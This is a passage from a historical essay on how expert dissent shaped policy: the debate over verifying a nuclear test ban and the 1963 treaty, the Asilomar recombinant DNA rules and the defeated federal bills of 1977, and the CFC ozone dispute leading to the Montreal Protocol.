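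Teller thought the Geneva experts had promised far too much. In October 1958 he told Gray, the President's national security adviser, that the Americans had first asked for 650 stations. He put the odds of any one drill hole hitting radioactive rock at about 1 in 40,000. He also said that the disagreement was only about how to interpret the facts, and that the interpretations depended largely on motives.

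New data soon cast doubt on the Geneva figures for underground explosions, which rested mainly on a single small test in Nevada in 1957. In late 1958 a further series, Hardtack II, seemed to show that explosions produced weaker tremors than the experts had assumed. A five-kiloton test would then look like a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. Teller felt vindicated, and told Strauss in December that tests of up to 20 kilotons could now pass undetected. *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958) records that Teller complained that the American delegation had disregarded his warning, and said he was prepared to resign if speaking out cost him his post.

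Killian's committee, most of whose members favoured a ban, itself published the main points of the new data in January 1959. Soviet negotiators refused to discuss the data and challenged the American estimates. They were partly right, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

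The theory of *decoupling* reduced confidence further. A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong shock. In a large cavity, the hot gas spreads out first and presses much more gently on the walls, so less of the energy becomes a tremor. Bethe's panel had already warned that explosions might produce weaker tremors than expected. Latter worked out how to weaken the tremor deliberately, perhaps by a factor of 200, so that a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one.

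The physicist Robert Bacher reported in 1959 that hiding even a 10-kiloton explosion would take a hole of about a million cubic metres, or a sphere some 125 metres across. He doubted that anyone would dig one, but he found no error in the theory. Bethe checked it too and admitted that his own earlier assumption had been wrong. In 1966 a small American test in a salt cavity confirmed that decoupling works, though it weakened the signal by a factor of about 70.

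### From detection to inspections

In July 1959 George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor, briefed Eisenhower on the combined effect. Using the mistaken earthquake figures, he said that unless inspectors examined about 1,715 tremors a year, they would have a negligible chance of catching even one of a series of tests below five kilotons. Eisenhower concluded that underground tests appeared impossible to control.

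Some of his advisers thought this was the wrong standard. Christian Herter, the Secretary of State, was willing to accept an imperfect system, because a government that risked exposure with every test might decide not to cheat. The CIA's member of Bethe's panel had argued in 1958 that even a much smaller network would deter a serious programme of secret tests. Conservative Republicans in the Senate wanted a system that would catch every violation, which in effect required the ban's supporters to prove that the Soviet Union could not cheat undetected. The new data did much more damage to the case for a treaty under the senators' standard than under Herter's.

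The negotiators responded to the uncertainty by bargaining over a quota of inspections. In 1960 the United States proposed to ban underground tests only if they produced tremors above magnitude 4.75, equivalent to about 20 kilotons, and to inspect a fifth of the unexplained tremors above that size, which meant about 20 visits a year to Soviet territory. Soviet negotiators would discuss numbers only at a summit of national leaders, due in Paris that May. The summit collapsed after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane on 1 May. In July the Soviet Union offered three visits a year.

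The Soviet Union ended the halt in testing on 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, but negotiations continued. By 1962 an American research programme called Vela had found fewer earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests than officials had feared, and the United States reduced its request to between eight and ten inspections. Early in 1963 President Kennedy privately authorised his negotiator to settle for five. Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would allow two or three. He suspected that the inspectors would be spies, with some reason, since Eisenhower had valued inspection as a way to get observers into the country. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was.

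### The treaty of 1963

A narrower agreement could avoid the quarrel. The United States could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space fairly well from outside the Soviet Union, so a ban on these needed no inspectors. It would also end most of the fallout that had alarmed the public. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev, who had long rejected this idea, proposed it in a speech in East Berlin. When the American and British envoys reached Moscow two weeks later, they raised a complete ban again, and Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The three governments signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty on 5 August.

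Two-thirds of the US senators voting still had to approve the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's military leaders, could probably have defeated it, and in April they had insisted on the need for tests "in all environments". They agreed to support the treaty on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-maintained weapons laboratories, readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere, and better monitoring of other countries.

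Teller testified against the treaty before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that August. He argued mainly that the country needed atmospheric tests to develop a defence against missiles. His old argument that underground tests could be hidden no longer applied, because the treaty allowed underground tests. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19.

### What the dissent changed

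The treaty came five years after Pauling's petition and omitted the ban on underground tests that the petition had sought. Teller's proposal of October 1958 was much closer to the result. He had told Gray that if there had to be a ban, it should cover only tests the parties could police, meaning all tests in the atmosphere and the oceans, and underground tests large enough for instruments to detect. He opposed the treaty in 1963 even though it was more lenient than his proposal on underground tests, allowing them at any size as long as no debris crossed the testing country's border.

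Officials certainly knew of Teller's views, and some evidence suggests that they relied on them. John McCone, who succeeded Strauss at the AEC, had asked Gray to hear Teller in 1958. In January 1959 McCone pressed for a ban on atmospheric tests alone, which the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, rejected as politically impossible. By about March, Eisenhower was leaning toward such a ban, and in April he formally offered it to the Soviet Union.

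Eisenhower also had other reasons. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* shows that he cited recent articles about strontium-90, which came from the critics' side. Killian had also warned him that no one could guarantee a system for detecting small tests, according to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President* from the same period. The doubts about verification therefore did not depend on Teller. When Teller visited McCone, by then head of the CIA, in July 1962 to warn against an unverified ban, McCone replied that there was no danger of one, according to his *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by McCone, July 27*.

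The governments probably would not have agreed on a complete ban even without the dissent. The strongest rival explanation for the failure is Khrushchev's refusal to admit more than a few inspectors, which came from his fear of spies. The Joint Chiefs also wanted to continue testing for military reasons and could threaten the treaty in the Senate. But these obstacles were partly connected to the scientific dispute. The more tremors that might be bombs, the more inspections Washington had to demand, and each extra inspection made a Soviet refusal more likely. The best chance for a complete ban was probably between early 1959 and the spring of 1960, when Khrushchev was making concessions and American officials were working from the wrong earthquake figures. Air Force analysts, not Teller, made that error, though he exploited it.

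The dissent, together with Soviet secrecy and military demands, narrowed the ban but did not block it. The narrower ban let the superpowers move their tests underground and continue developing weapons for decades. Instruments can now detect tests above one kiloton with high probability, which removes much of Teller's technical objection. Governments signed a complete ban in 1996, but the United States has not ratified it and it has never entered into force.

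## Recombinant DNA: dissent at Asilomar and the defeat of a federal law, 1973–1982

Unlike the physicists who argued about nuclear tests as advisers to governments, the biologists who argued about recombinant DNA in the 1970s were mostly arguing about their own experiments, and at first they could settle the matter among themselves. In 1975 some of the most famous people in the field opposed a set of safety rules and lost within a day. Two years later scientists opposed a proposed federal law on the same research, and it did not pass.

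### Tumour-virus genes in a gut bacterium

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from different organisms. The 1973 method relies on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular sequences. One of them, EcoRI, leaves "sticky" ends that attach to any other end cut by the same enzyme, so pieces from two species join easily. The joined piece then needs a vector to carry it into a host bacterium, which copies the new DNA every time it divides. The vector is usually a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy) or a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). The usual host was K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that laboratories had grown since the 1920s.

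Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, combined these steps in 1973. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good* (2025), James Watson thought the procedure now "needed only a child's mind to master".

Concern about recombinant DNA arose two years before the method was developed. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to join bacterial genes to SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His student Janet Mertz wanted to find out whether the virus's DNA would multiply inside *E. coli*. In June 1971 she described the plan at the Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so bacteria that escaped might carry tumour genes into people and multiply there. Berg consulted other colleagues, and by the autumn he had postponed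 the *E. coli* part of the work.

Biologists already had some reassuring evidence about SV40 itself. The virus had contaminated early polio vaccine, and by 1973 the available data on several million recipients showed no change in their cancer rates. But none of those people had carried the virus's genes in a bacterium that could live in the gut.

Watson favored caution at this point. At a meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. Fredrickson, who later directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), quotes Watson as replying that he could not accept the deaths so easily, because the victims might have no connection with the experiments.

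### The letter of July 1974

In June 1973 Boyer described the new method at a Gordon Conference, an informal summer meeting for researchers in New Hampshire. The participants still there on the last morning voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg. He and six others, including Watson, met for a day in April 1974. Their letter appeared in July with eleven signatures.

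In it, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment:

- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those bacteria did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

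For experiments that joined ordinary animal DNA to plasmids or phages, they asked only that researchers weigh the plans carefully. They acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting in early 1975.

Cohen signed the committee's letter only after a dispute. Nobody at the April meeting specialised in plasmids, and he worried that the restrictions would fall on his own field. By one account that Fredrickson repeats, Cohen threatened to publish his own letter, and Berg then invited him to sign the committee's. Berg thus secured the signature of a likely public opponent before the public heard of the matter.

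Everyone in the field observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, although it was voluntary and one ambitious laboratory could have broken it. The scientists had some help in maintaining it. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, reports that Britain's Medical Research Council in effect banned the deferred experiments. One company that sold restriction enzymes enclosed a notice telling buyers not to use them for such work. A researcher who disagreed with the moratorium could also expect a new decision in about seven months, so breaking it would have gained little and seriously damaged the researcher's reputation.

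### Four days at Asilomar

Berg chose the participants for the February 1975 conference. David Baltimore, another organiser, opened it by warning them that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

The first serious quarrel came on the second day, over a report on plasmids and phages. Its five authors, who included Cohen, sorted experiments into six classes and proposed to forbid the most dangerous. Joshua Lederberg said he feared legislation. Ephraim Anderson, the British bacteriologist, asked which of the authors had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they had to admit that they had too little experience. Watson then called for ending the moratorium without the kind of restrictions the report proposed.

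Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist and one of the organisers, immediately asked Watson what had changed in six months. It was a good question, because most of the experiments that might have shown the danger to be small were on hold. Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks, which is a reason to distrust any particular set of rules but not evidence of safety.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, then asked whether anyone in the room believed the work carried absolutely no hazard. This reversed the burden of proof that Robert Kehoe had set for leaded gasoline, because anyone who answered yes had to be certain that the work was safe.

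Andrew Lewis, who wanted more caution, had more success than Watson. Most of the panel on animal viruses thought that the existing federal rules for moderately risky tumour viruses were enough. Lewis refused to sign and wrote a minority report insisting on safer vectors as well. A day later the panel issued an amended report that endorsed both kinds of protection, and all eight signatories agreed to it. The conference's final statement largely took the same position. Lewis may not deserve all the credit, since Brenner was promoting safer organisms at the same time.

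Science for the People, the group that wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say, had the least effect. The signatories of its letter included Jonathan Beckwith of Harvard, who had led the first team to isolate a gene. The organisers had invited him, but he could not come, and they turned down the younger member he suggested instead. Participants received copies of the letter on the third morning but never formally discussed it. The organisers had also kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, so the conference had no obvious place for the group's main objection, that scientists should not decide alone.

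### Grading the risks

By the third day the participants were close to deadlock. Some were reluctant to call any experiment dangerous because they feared the moratorium would become permanent. Others thought governments would ban the research if scientists seemed careless. Peterson quotes Berg as recalling that the idea of estimating the risk of each type of experiment and matching the precautions to it "turned the debate around." Participants who disagreed about whether recombinant DNA was dangerous could still agree that putting monkey genes into *E. coli* called for more care than swapping genes between two bacteria that already exchange them in nature.

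The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* set out four levels:

| Level | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes naturally | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; putting frog genes into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
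| Moderate | Putting genes from primates or tumour viruses into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory, weakened hosts and vectors |
| High | Work that could make an organism severely dangerous to people or the environment | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested hosts and vectors |

Scientists were to postpone a few experiments altogether, including copying the genes of highly dangerous microbes, copying toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that made a harmful product.

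Brenner's main contribution was the weakened hosts and vectors. Airlocks and cabinets are *physical* containment, which can fail if someone is careless. *Biological* containment uses bacteria, plasmids and phages that cannot survive or spread outside the laboratory, so that an escape would do little harm. After Brenner's session, a group of phage specialists worked late into the night and by morning had designed a safer phage. Biological containment offered impatient researchers a way to start work while giving worried ones a safeguard that did not depend on everybody following the rules.

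In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues took the nearly unanimous result as a sign that these unplanned sessions had been useful. They were judging their own conference, but Berg's separate recollection about the graded risks fits their view.

Lawyers gave the scientists another reason to agree. On the third evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained that courts might hold them liable for an accident and that the Secretary of Labor might regulate their laboratories as workplaces. Lederberg opposed written rules because he feared outside control, but most of his colleagues concluded from the same threat that they should write rules before someone else did.

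The organisers spent that night drafting, and the participants argued over the text until lunch. Lederberg, Watson and Cohen voted against it, and Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later said that they had too, which makes at least five opponents. There were also many doubts that this count does not include. Anderson, who had mocked the plasmid report, voted in favour, and explained years later that he had not had time to consider all the issues and so could not be completely negative.

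### Why the opponents lost in 1975

The NIH's new advisory committee adopted the statement the next day. This gave the rules financial force, because the agency paid for the great majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withdraw its support from anyone who ignored them. From then on, a biologist who agreed with Watson had to persuade the NIH as well as other biologists.

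The organisers listened to the dissent for four days and conceded points of wording, but Watson and Lederberg did not get the outcome they wanted. They probably hurt their case by offering no other plan. Watson wanted to resume work without detailed restrictions, Lederberg worried about legislation, and Cohen's protest at the vote was about procedure.

The rules faced a greater threat in the summer of 1975, when the NIH committee drafted permanent guidelines that many biologists considered weaker than the Asilomar statement. Berg objected, and 48 biologists at a Cold Spring Harbor workshop signed a protest. In December the committee tightened the draft. So the expert opposition that changed the rules in 1975 came mostly from people who wanted them stricter.

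The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. They graded physical containment from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (with airlocks and showers), and biological containment from EK1 (the standard K-12 strain) to EK3. An EK2 strain had to be so weak that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding the strain to animals to confirm its safety.

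### The bills of 1977

The NIH had no legal power to regulate companies or anyone else who worked without its money, so the guidelines did not bind them. Some local governments also did not want to leave the matter to the NIH. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new containment laboratory, Mayor Alfred Vellucci asked whether scientists might create a monster. The city council stopped the research for three months and appointed a board of residents, including a nun and an engineer, who listened to more than 100 hours of testimony. On the board's advice, the city wrote the NIH guidelines into local law, with some additions.

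Many biologists feared that every town would set different rules. Singer (1977) warned a colleague about this in March and argued that the NIH guidelines should apply to all recombinant DNA research, including that of private companies. A federal law might have suited her side at that stage.

Congress considered several bills. Under Senator Edward Kennedy's, the President would appoint an 11-member commission to license and inspect laboratories. Six members had to be people who had never worked in biological research. Representative Paul Rogers sponsored a milder House bill, which left regulation to the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, advised by a committee. In *Legislating the Laboratories*, a *New York Times* article from the summer of 1977, the science journalist Walter Sullivan observed that Congress was moving towards a law just as several of the people who had first raised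 the alarm were deciding that the work was safe.

Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, changed his mind more than most. In August 1974 he answered Berg's letter with a 16-page memorandum, sent to hundreds of biologists, in which he promised to stop his own deferred experiments and asked for tighter restrictions in some areas. At Asilomar he proposed weakening K-12 so that it could multiply only under special laboratory conditions, and by 1977 he reported that he had done so. In April he wrote to Fredrickson with evidence for relaxing the guidelines, and he circulated many copies of the letter, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a 1977 article hostile to regulation. In June Curtiss (1977) wrote again about how to define recombinant DNA in legislation.

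That summer about 50 scientists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to consider whether K-12 could become dangerous. Researchers, including some from the British public health laboratories where Anderson worked, described tests on human volunteers which suggested that the strain could not establish itself outside the laboratory. In July, Sherwood Gorbach of Tufts University's medical school reported to Fredrickson that the participants agreed unanimously that nobody could turn K-12 into an epidemic germ by inserting DNA into it. Their conclusion addressed the fear that had started the controversy, but it did not cover other host organisms or someone who deliberately set out to make a weapon.

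In 1973, participants in the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids had asked for an inquiry into the dangers, but at the 1977 conference 137 participants signed a letter to Congress against the Kennedy bill. At another Gordon Conference, 140 of the 164 biologists present signed a similar protest, in which they wrote that nobody had found any sign of actual danger. Some opponents compared the bills to the Soviet Union's suppression of genetics under Trofim Lysenko. Sullivan thought the comparison doubtful because Congress was trying to judge safety, not to rule on scientific truth as Soviet officials had done.

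Kennedy eventually withdrew support for his own bill. Legislators had introduced 16 bills by 1978, and Congress passed none of them.

### What defeated the bills

Congress plainly knew of the scientists' opposition. Kennedy retreated after months of it, which is fairly good evidence that he took it into account, and Distillations attributes his retreat to that pressure. Peterson also mentions disagreement among members of Congress, and the public's fears were fading as the experiments continued without accidents.

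Without the opposition, Congress would probably have passed something like the Rogers bill. Sullivan reported that many researchers thought such a bill was the best they could hope for, since it would at least protect them from local councils. Much of their campaign targeted the Kennedy version. They seem to have set out to narrow a law and ended up blocking it.

The existing guidelines made it easier for Congress to do nothing, because most of the research would still be under NIH rules if the bills failed. The government also found a way to apply the guidelines to companies without a new law. Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, had the Food and Drug Administration announce that it would approve recombinant DNA products only if their makers had followed the guidelines. The scientists therefore defeated the proposed law, but the precautions remained in place,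 at least for the time being.

Opposition to the bills was more informative when it came from converts. Lederberg had been against regulation throughout. In June 1977 he warned California's senators that the bills endangered scientific freedom, much as he had warned his colleagues at Asilomar (Lederberg 1977). He would probably have written the same letter whether or not the danger had shrunk, so a senator could learn little from it about the danger. Curtiss had stopped his own experiments and demanded stricter rules, so senators could learn much more from his statement that the evidence had changed.

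Watson signed the 1974 letter but turned against it within months, before the new evidence existed, so he fits neither description well. He later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response" and said he had been a "jackass" to sign.

The scientists who changed their minds also had interests at stake. Boyer had co-founded a company, Genentech, in 1976 to sell products of the technique. Berg told a California legislator that he was "insulted and dismayed" by one state bill. The threat of legislation may have made such scientists more willing to announce their change of mind. But self-interest can't explain the results from Falmouth, which came largely from the expertise in infectious disease that Anderson had found missing at Asilomar.

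The contrast between 1975 and 1977 is consistent with the idea that experts who changed their minds carry more weight than those who objected all along. It can't prove that idea, because the opponents in 1977 were also far more numerous, had better evidence, and were trying to stop a divided Congress from acting. In 1975, Watson and Lederberg had to stop a funding agency that was ready to act the next day.

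### How the rules were relaxed

In February 1978 Berg drafted a revision of his 1974 letter. He wrote that more than 250 studies with recombinant DNA had given no indication of harm, and that the previous four years had "strikingly altered our assessment". He never published the revision, because by then the bills were failing and the NIH was already revising the guidelines.

The Asilomar organisers had called in their statement for stricter protection at the beginning and regular reassessment, and the NIH had included a procedure for amending its guidelines. The NIH first relaxed them substantially at the end of 1978, especially for experiments in *E. coli*. In January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. By then it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects. In 1982 the Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made in *E. coli*, the first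 medicine produced with the technique.

The guidelines still apply to institutions that take NIH money for this research, although they now place few constraints on most of it. In August 2026 the agency published a draft policy to replace them. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new policy would cover natural disease-causing microbes and toxins as well as genetically modified organisms, and would reduce paperwork for low-risk research. It would apply to all such work at any institution that receives NIH funding, whoever pays for the project. The public could comment until 19 October.

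### Were the opponents right?

None of the epidemics or cancers that people feared in 1974 has appeared. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) finds wide agreement that the research turned out to be fairly safe. Scientists later learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the laboratory combinations were less novel than they had seemed. The people who thought the danger was small were closer to the truth than those who thought it might be large.

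The usual reply is that nobody could have known this in 1975. Fredrickson argues that anyone who judges the conference must leave out both the safety record since then and the benefits of the research. Grace adds that a person can sensibly take precautions against an unlikely disaster, so the signers of the 1974 letter were not necessarily wrong about the odds. She also reports that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better.

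The reply is mostly right but slightly overstated. Anderson and his colleague William Smith had brought their reassuring evidence about K-12 to Asilomar, and the plasmid panel considered such points in its report, but the participants had too little time to absorb them. They mainly lacked knowledge of what foreign genes would do inside the bacteria, which they could hardly get without doing the experiments. Given that ignorance, a seven-month halt on two types of experiment, followed by graded rules, was reasonable. Watson and Lederberg lacked this knowledge too. In 1975 they argued from the freedom of research and the difficulty of measuring risk, so the later safety record supports their conclusion more than their reasons.

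Lederberg's prediction about legislation is harder to assess. Cambridge did write the guidelines into law, and Congress might have done the same. Baltimore believes that things would have been "a lot worse" if the scientists had not acted first. He and Lederberg could both be right, since press reports from Asilomar helped to alarm the public, and the resulting rules later gave Congress a reason not to legislate. Scientists who remember the conference as a success have tended to agree with Baltimore, and in 2014 some of them called for a similar conference on dangerous virus research.

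The opponents' case is strongest for the later 1970s. After the Falmouth workshop, biologists had good evidence that the main fear about K-12 was unfounded, yet the NIH took well over a year to relax the rules substantially. During that time researchers still had to compete for scarce containment laboratories or pay to build them. Berg had spent tens of thousands of dollars adapting his own.

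## Ozone: a treaty signed while scientists still disagreed, 1974–1987

The recombinant DNA rules mainly bound researchers who depended on one funding agency, but protecting the ozone layer meant restricting an industry that sold its products worldwide. Governments nevertheless agreed to restrictions in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, while scientists still disagreed about why ozone was vanishing over Antarctica and had no firm evidence of losses elsewhere.

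Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that can damage DNA and cause cancer. Some scientists suspected that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, threatened this ozone. A General Motors team led by Thomas Midgley had developed CFCs for refrigerators. They aren't flammable or toxic, and companies later used them to propel aerosol sprays, blow foam and clean electronics.

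### The hypothesis of 1974

In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock built an instrument that could detect traces of CFCs in the air. Nearly all the CFCs ever released seemed to still be there. He wrote in 1973 that CFCs posed "no conceivable hazard". According to the Lawrence Hall of Science's *A Mystery Solved*, he later found that this statement was completely wrong.

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what eventually became of these compounds. They published their answer in June 1974:

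1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes CFCs. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them.
2. Moving air slowly carries them upward. A molecule lasts between 40 and 150 years.
3. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres, CFCs meet ultraviolet light energetic enough to break them apart, which releases chlorine atoms.
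4. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
5. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a single oxygen atom. The two oxygen atoms pair up, and the chlorine is free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine can then destroy another ozone molecule. It stops when it reacts with something else, such as methane, but other reactions can release it again. Each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, according to a lecture slide from Columbia University.

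The slow ascent mattered for policy because, even if emissions stayed constant, the amount of CFCs in the air would reach 10 to 30 times the 1974 level, and any damage would probably keep growing for some time after people noticed it. Molina and Rowland acknowledged that they had considered only reactions between gases, because chemists knew almost nothing about how chlorine behaved on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere.

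### The case for waiting

Harold Schiff, a chemist in Toronto who worked on the problem, recalled that the manufacturers replied that nobody had proved that CFCs reached the stratosphere, that they broke up there, or that the chlorine destroyed ozone. In his account, measurements in 1975 and 1976 answered all three objections.

DuPont, which had about a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity, ran a full-page advertisement in 1975. EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster* quotes the advertisement's warning against letting "a valuable industry" be "hypothesized out of existence". Rowland answered that the companies' belief that CFCs were safe to release was also a hypothesis, and that they had no data to support it. DuPont asked for two or three years of research before any regulation and promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat.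 Robert Kehoe had made almost the same promise about leaded gasoline in 1925. This time the industry did not control the research. It gave several million dollars to academic scientists, but government agencies paid for much of the other work.

The industry also hired Richard Scorer, a British professor of theoretical mechanics, to promote its views, according to Skepticblog's *Reflections on another environmental debate* (2012), which follows the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. Scorer toured the United States arguing that the atmosphere was too robust for human activity to do it much harm. He was an expert in how air moves, but the dispute was mostly about chemistry. Other critics argued that ozone levels already rose and fell naturally by a few percent. Physics Today reported the reply in 1975, which was that a lower average would still increase the total ultraviolet dose reaching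 the ground.

Lovelock was a more serious opponent because he had discovered the build-up of CFCs. In 1980 he and the writer Michael Allaby argued that a ban was premature. The Christian Science Monitor's *Spray cans and the perils of environmental dissent* reports that they accepted that there might be a danger and that further evidence might make a ban necessary. They feared that false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one. They also complained that American referees had helped keep an earlier article of theirs from being published.

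The official estimates gave them some support. Molina and Rowland had predicted that the ozone layer would lose 7 to 13 percent over a century, according to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992). Successive panels of the National Academy of Sciences then revised the figure:

| Academy report | Predicted eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 percent |
| 1979 | 16.5 percent |
| Early 1980s | 2 to 4 percent |

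The first two figures come from *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980), and the last from *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). According to Reason, by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase.

The estimates changed because the models combined as many as 150 reactions and their results depended heavily on assumptions about future emissions. In 1976, Rowland himself published findings on chlorine nitrate, a compound that temporarily keeps chlorine away from ozone, and these weakened the case for a time (New Statesman, 2012). A British government report described the estimates as being of doubtful significance. The criticism was fair, but it applied to the low estimates as much as to the high ones.

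### Spray cans, then stalemate

American officials acted before the estimates settled. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the Academy confirmed its findings. The same year, Oregon banned CFC aerosols, and Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. In 1977 Congress authorised the EPA to regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. This was close to the standard the *Ethyl* judges had accepted for lead a year earlier, and the manufacturers' demand for proof had little legal force under it.

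By October 1978 the United States had banned CFCs in most aerosols. Regulators exempted a few essential uses and regarded the rest as frivolous, according to a summary of Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (1993). Canada and Sweden took similar steps. The use of CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and foam, which was harder to give up, stayed unregulated.

In 1980 the EPA proposed to extend the rules to these uses and eventually ban CFCs. DuPont helped organise a coalition against the proposal, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The Academy's lower estimates and the new Reagan administration then removed most of the pressure for regulation, and DuPont stopped funding research on substitutes.

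International talks stalled as well. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to restrict aerosols, as they already had. The European Community preferred its own existing rule, a cap on production capacity, which its manufacturers could meet easily because they had capacity to spare. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research and protect the ozone layer, but it set no limits on CFCs.

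### The hole and DuPont's reversal

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone over their station had fallen about 40 percent since the 1960s. No model had predicted such a drop. It was far too large to dismiss as natural variation of a few percent, but it also didn't match Molina and Rowland's theory, which implied a slow, worldwide thinning. Some scientists suspected chlorine chemistry. NOAA, the US atmospheric agency, explained before its 1987 flights over Antarctica that others thought changed winds were bringing ozone-poor air up from below.

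In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, reviewed the company's position. CFC use was growing again, and their models showed significant ozone loss under almost every scenario of continued growth. That September DuPont called for a worldwide limit on emissions. After a decade of using scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, it now used it as a reason for a limit. The company said that the uncertainties remained large and might take decades to resolve, that current emissions posed no immediate danger, and that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth.

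The statement also said that substitutes could be on the market in about five years if governments provided the incentive. This weakened the position of the European manufacturers, who still maintained that alternatives were unavailable or too expensive.

Formal negotiations began in December 1986. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, describes them in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). He recalls finding an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, a French manufacturer. In 1987 officials in Reagan's own administration tried to reverse the American position, and some suggested people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and Reagan chose strong controls.

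Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then cut it by 20 percent by mid-1993 and by another 30 percent by mid-1998. It also froze consumption of halons, related chemicals that contain bromine.

### What the signers knew

On the day of signing, the evidence that chlorine was responsible for the Antarctic hole was strong and growing, but nobody had established the cause. Six days earlier, scientists at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory had published measurements from the previous year's expedition, and JPL's *Chlorine Linked to Annual Depletion of Atmospheric Ozone* (1987) called reactions that release chlorine on ice crystals a "probable cause". But according to Benedick, most scientists still considered the hole an anomaly that might be natural. Elsewhere, thirty years of measurements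 showed no statistically significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease.

The decisive data were collected on 16 September, the day the treaty was signed, when a NASA research plane flew south from Chile into the ozone hole. Its instruments recorded about 500 times the normal concentration of chlorine monoxide, and ozone fell where chlorine monoxide rose. According to a NOAA history of the mission, the results had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting. But Benedick dates the first announcement to about two weeks after the signing, and a newspaper report, *Ozone layer loss worst on record*, also describes a NASA scientist releasing preliminary findings at about that time. Delegates may have heard rumours, but the 16 September flight cannot have shaped a text they signed that day.

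Proof came in stages. In late November 1987, laboratory chemists showed that the proposed reactions on ice were plausible. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of more than 100 scientists led by NASA's Robert Watson, concluded that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the hole. The panel also found that ozone over much of the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0 percent since 1969, with larger losses in winter.

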